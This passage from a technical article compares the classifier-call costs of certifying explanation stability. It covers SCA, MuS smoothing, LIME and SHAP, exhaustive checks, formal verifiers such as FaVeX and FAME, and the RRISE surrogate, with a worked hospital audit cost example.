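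This comparison changes substantially once it includes the classifier calls needed to produce the explanations. The standard LIME software runs the classifier on 1,000 masked copies of an image by default. The version of SHAP that works on any classifier defaults to 2,048 samples plus two per feature, which is 2,440 for 196 patches. SCA's 151 calls therefore add about 15% to the number of calls a LIME explanation requires.

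Explaining a smoothed classifier takes 64 times as many calls as explaining the unsmoothed classifier, because each of LIME's 1,000 copies needs its own smoothed prediction. LIME then takes 64,000 calls and SHAP about 156,000. The MuS certificate adds very few calls by comparison. With LIME, there is no longer any number of certificates at which MuS takes fewer calls than SCA.

The same multiplication applies when a user runs SCA on a smoothed classifier. Each of the 150 random additions needs 64 calls, so one radius takes 9,600 calls, plus 64 for the explanation. A curve of 20 radii would take 192,000 calls, or twice that for joint confidence. Jin and colleagues' experiment on mild smoothing used 32 masks, which halves these figures.

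A smoothed prediction that uses 64 calls may take much less than 64 times as long as an ordinary one, because a graphics processor can run many masked copies as one batch. Batching doesn't reduce the total computation, or the bill if a service charges per image.

### The price of an audit

To convert these counts into costs, suppose a service charges a flat rate of one dollar per thousand images. The costs below are proportional to this rate. The hospital wants predictions, LIME explanations and stability certificates for 1,000 photographs.

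With the original classifier, the predictions cost $1, the explanations $1,000 and the SCA certificates at one radius $151. If the hospital wants 90% confidence that all 1,000 estimated stability rates are within 0.1 of their true values, each explanation needs 496 samples and the certificates cost $497. Curves covering 20 radii, without that joint confidence, would cost about $3,000.

With MuS, the predictions cost $64, the certificates another $64 and the explanations $64,000. The hospital could save most of this by computing the LIME explanations on the original classifier and certifying them on the smoothed one, but different patches may matter to the smoothed classifier.

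Gaussian certificates for the same photographs would cost about $100,000, because Cohen and colleagues estimated a probability very precisely and with 99.9% confidence, while SCA's settings allow an error of 10 percentage points. SCA would also be expensive at equally strict settings.

### Checking every small addition

At radius 1, an exhaustive check takes fewer calls than SCA. If no class changes, it also gives a worst-case guarantee for the unmodified classifier. There is no reason to sample at this radius or to smooth the classifier just to certify a single patch.

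Xue and colleagues themselves used the one-patch check on unsmoothed networks, to test whether adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately altered images, makes explanations more stable. They tried every one-patch addition on 250 ImageNet images, using several adversarially trained ResNet50 networks and the MuS version of each. On their grid of 64 patches, this takes 49 calls per image, or 12,250 calls per unsmoothed network. A MuS version with 64 masks needs 784,000 calls.

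The cost of the exhaustive check rises quickly with the radius. In the hospital's case, it would be 15 cents per photograph at radius 1, about $11 at radius 2, about $530 at radius 3 and about $19,000 at radius 4, where there are 19.2 million masks. MuS can in principle certify four patches with 64 calls at λ = 1/8, so in this range no other method that only queries the classifier can practically match its worst-case guarantee.

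Checking an unstable explanation rarely takes the full number of classifier calls, because the check can stop at the first addition that changes the class. If 40 of the 147 spare patches each change the class, testing single patches in random order finds one of them in fewer than four tries on average. The full number is needed only when the explanation is hard stable or nearly so. It therefore makes sense to finish each radius before starting the next.

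Short texts can be checked exhaustively. In a 28-token tweet, only 21 tokens remain to be added to the explanation. There are 232 masks within radius 2 and 7,547 within radius 4, fewer than the calls SCA needs for a single radius when the classifier averages over 64 masks. Checking all 2,097,152 possible extensions would take about 35 minutes at a thousand calls a second. For RoBERTa on such tweets, a user could establish hard stability at every radius without smoothing, which MuS cannot do at any λ.

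### Proofs from the network's weights

An exhaustive check works only for a finite list of changes. If pixels may take any value within a range, there are infinitely many inputs, and proving something about all of them requires knowledge of the network's internals. In formal verification, a program called a verifier uses the network's weights to calculate limits on every class score over a whole set of inputs. If these limits show that the predicted class always scores highest, no input in the set can change the prediction. This worst-case guarantee applies to the original network, without smoothing.

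Researchers use verifiers to construct explanations as well as to check them. They look for a set of pixels that, when held fixed, guarantees the prediction even if the other pixels change by up to a chosen amount. A common procedure starts with all pixels fixed and tries to release them one at a time. Each time, the verifier checks whether changing the new pixel and those already released, within the chosen amount, could change the class. The new pixel stays free if the verifier proves that no such change exists, and becomes part of the explanation if the verifier finds one.

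The verifier may also run out of time. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) gives an example with a small network that classifies breast cancer records with nine features. The verifier releases the first five features and finds a counterexample for the sixth. It times out on the seventh, releases the eighth and times out on the ninth. The usual procedure then reports features 6, 7 and 9 as the explanation, although 7 and 9 may be irrelevant.

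De Palma and colleagues instead put feature 7 in a separate group of unknowns and let it vary in later tests. The verifier then has more inputs to search for counterexamples, and it finds them for features 8 and 9. The result separates three features with a proven effect from one whose role is unclear. In an image of a handwritten digit, the usual explanation covered too much of the picture to be of much use, while the pixels with proven counterexamples formed a small, readable part of it.

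The main limitation is network size. Each query to an exact verifier can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network, so the linear scaling of SCA and MuS does not apply. According to De Palma and colleagues, earlier methods struggled beyond networks with tens of non-linear units or inputs with few features. Their method, FaVeX, covers networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. It reaches hundreds of thousands of units, including a network for handwritten digits with about 230,000. They report that in networks of that size, finding even one counterexample with the usual procedure can quickly become infeasible.

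*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) reduces the computation by working with a simplified version of the network and adding detail only where the proof requires it. Its experiments use small images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a traffic-sign dataset.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh et al., 2026) avoids exact verification for most of the work by using a faster method, which replaces the network with linear upper and lower bounds on its scores. These bounds are used to calculate the most that each pixel could contribute to a rival class. Suppose the predicted class leads by at least 1.0, and three pixels could reduce that lead by at most 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Releasing the first two is safe because together they could reduce the lead by at most 0.7. Releasing all three could reduce it by up to 1.2, so the proof fails.

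Adding up the contributions lets the method release many pixels at once. Testing pixels separately would not justify this, because two pixels that are each harmless alone can still change the class together. But the bounds overestimate what the network can do, so the explanation may include unnecessary pixels, and if the bounds are too loose, the method cannot release any pixels.

Boumazouza and colleagues describe their results as the first explanations of this kind for a ResNet on CIFAR-10. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, and the ImageNet images that Jin and colleagues used have about 49 times as many. None of these results shows that formal explanations are feasible for a Vision Transformer on images that large.

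The guarantees also differ in what they allow to change. De Palma and colleagues let brightness vary by at most 0.25 in their handwritten-digit example. A pixel with brightness 0.8 could fall to 0.55 but not to zero, so the proof does not cover blanking. A verifier could in principle prove hard stability by letting every pixel outside the explanation take any value between zero and its actual brightness. The resulting set of images includes every possible addition of patches, so a proof would hold at every radius. It also includes partly darkened images that no mask produces, and a counterexample among those would not disprove hard stability.

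### A learned substitute for repeated sampling

Gaussian smoothing takes so much computation because it starts afresh with every image. In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images at the speed Cohen and colleagues reported would take more than 1,500 hours on one graphics processor. They train a second network, the surrogate, to predict from the clean image how the votes over noisy copies would turn out. One run of the surrogate then replaces 10,000 classifier calls.

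The surrogate's estimate may be too high, so Park and colleagues correct it using images it was not trained on. For each of these images, they compare the surrogate's estimate with a cautious estimate from sampling. They choose an offset large enough to cover most of the differences and subtract it from every later estimate. If the surrogate predicts a vote share of 0.93 and the offset is 0.05, the corrected share is 0.88, which gives a radius of 0.29 when σ = 0.25. The method gives no certificate if the corrected share is one half or less.

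On four image collections, the method certified nearly as many correct predictions as sampling. The figures were 87.4% compared with 87.6% on FashionMNIST, the easiest collection, and 27.4% compared with 28.0% on Tiny ImageNet, the hardest. For the main results, Park and colleagues allowed a failure probability of 25% for both methods, while Cohen and colleagues allowed 0.1%. Park and colleagues also tested stricter levels for the surrogate, down to 1%.

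The surrogate's failure probability is also a weaker guarantee, because it is an average over images like those used for the correction, whereas sampling's applies to each image separately. The surrogate's radius could therefore be wrong much more often for an unusual kind of image. Park and colleagues acknowledge that users may have to repeat the correction if the images they receive change.

The method saves classifier calls only after many certificates, because preparing its training data takes 10,000 noisy calls per training image. It broke even after about 50,000 to 100,000 certificates. These numbers are close to the training set sizes, as expected when preparing a training image and certifying an image by sampling each take 10,000 calls. Compared with sampling methods that stop early on easy images, it broke even on CIFAR-10 after about 180,000 to 210,000 certificates.

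The user gets predictions from the surrogate, but the guarantee again covers a different model, the smoothed classifier. A positive radius means, at the stated confidence, that the smoothed classifier gives the surrogate's answer for every image within that distance. The theorem does not rule out the surrogate itself giving a different answer when somebody slightly alters the image.

RRISE certifies predictions and does not address which patches explain them. A similar surrogate for MuS could save at most 63 of the 64 calls per smoothed prediction. But it would replace an exact average with an estimate, so the certificate would no longer be deterministic.
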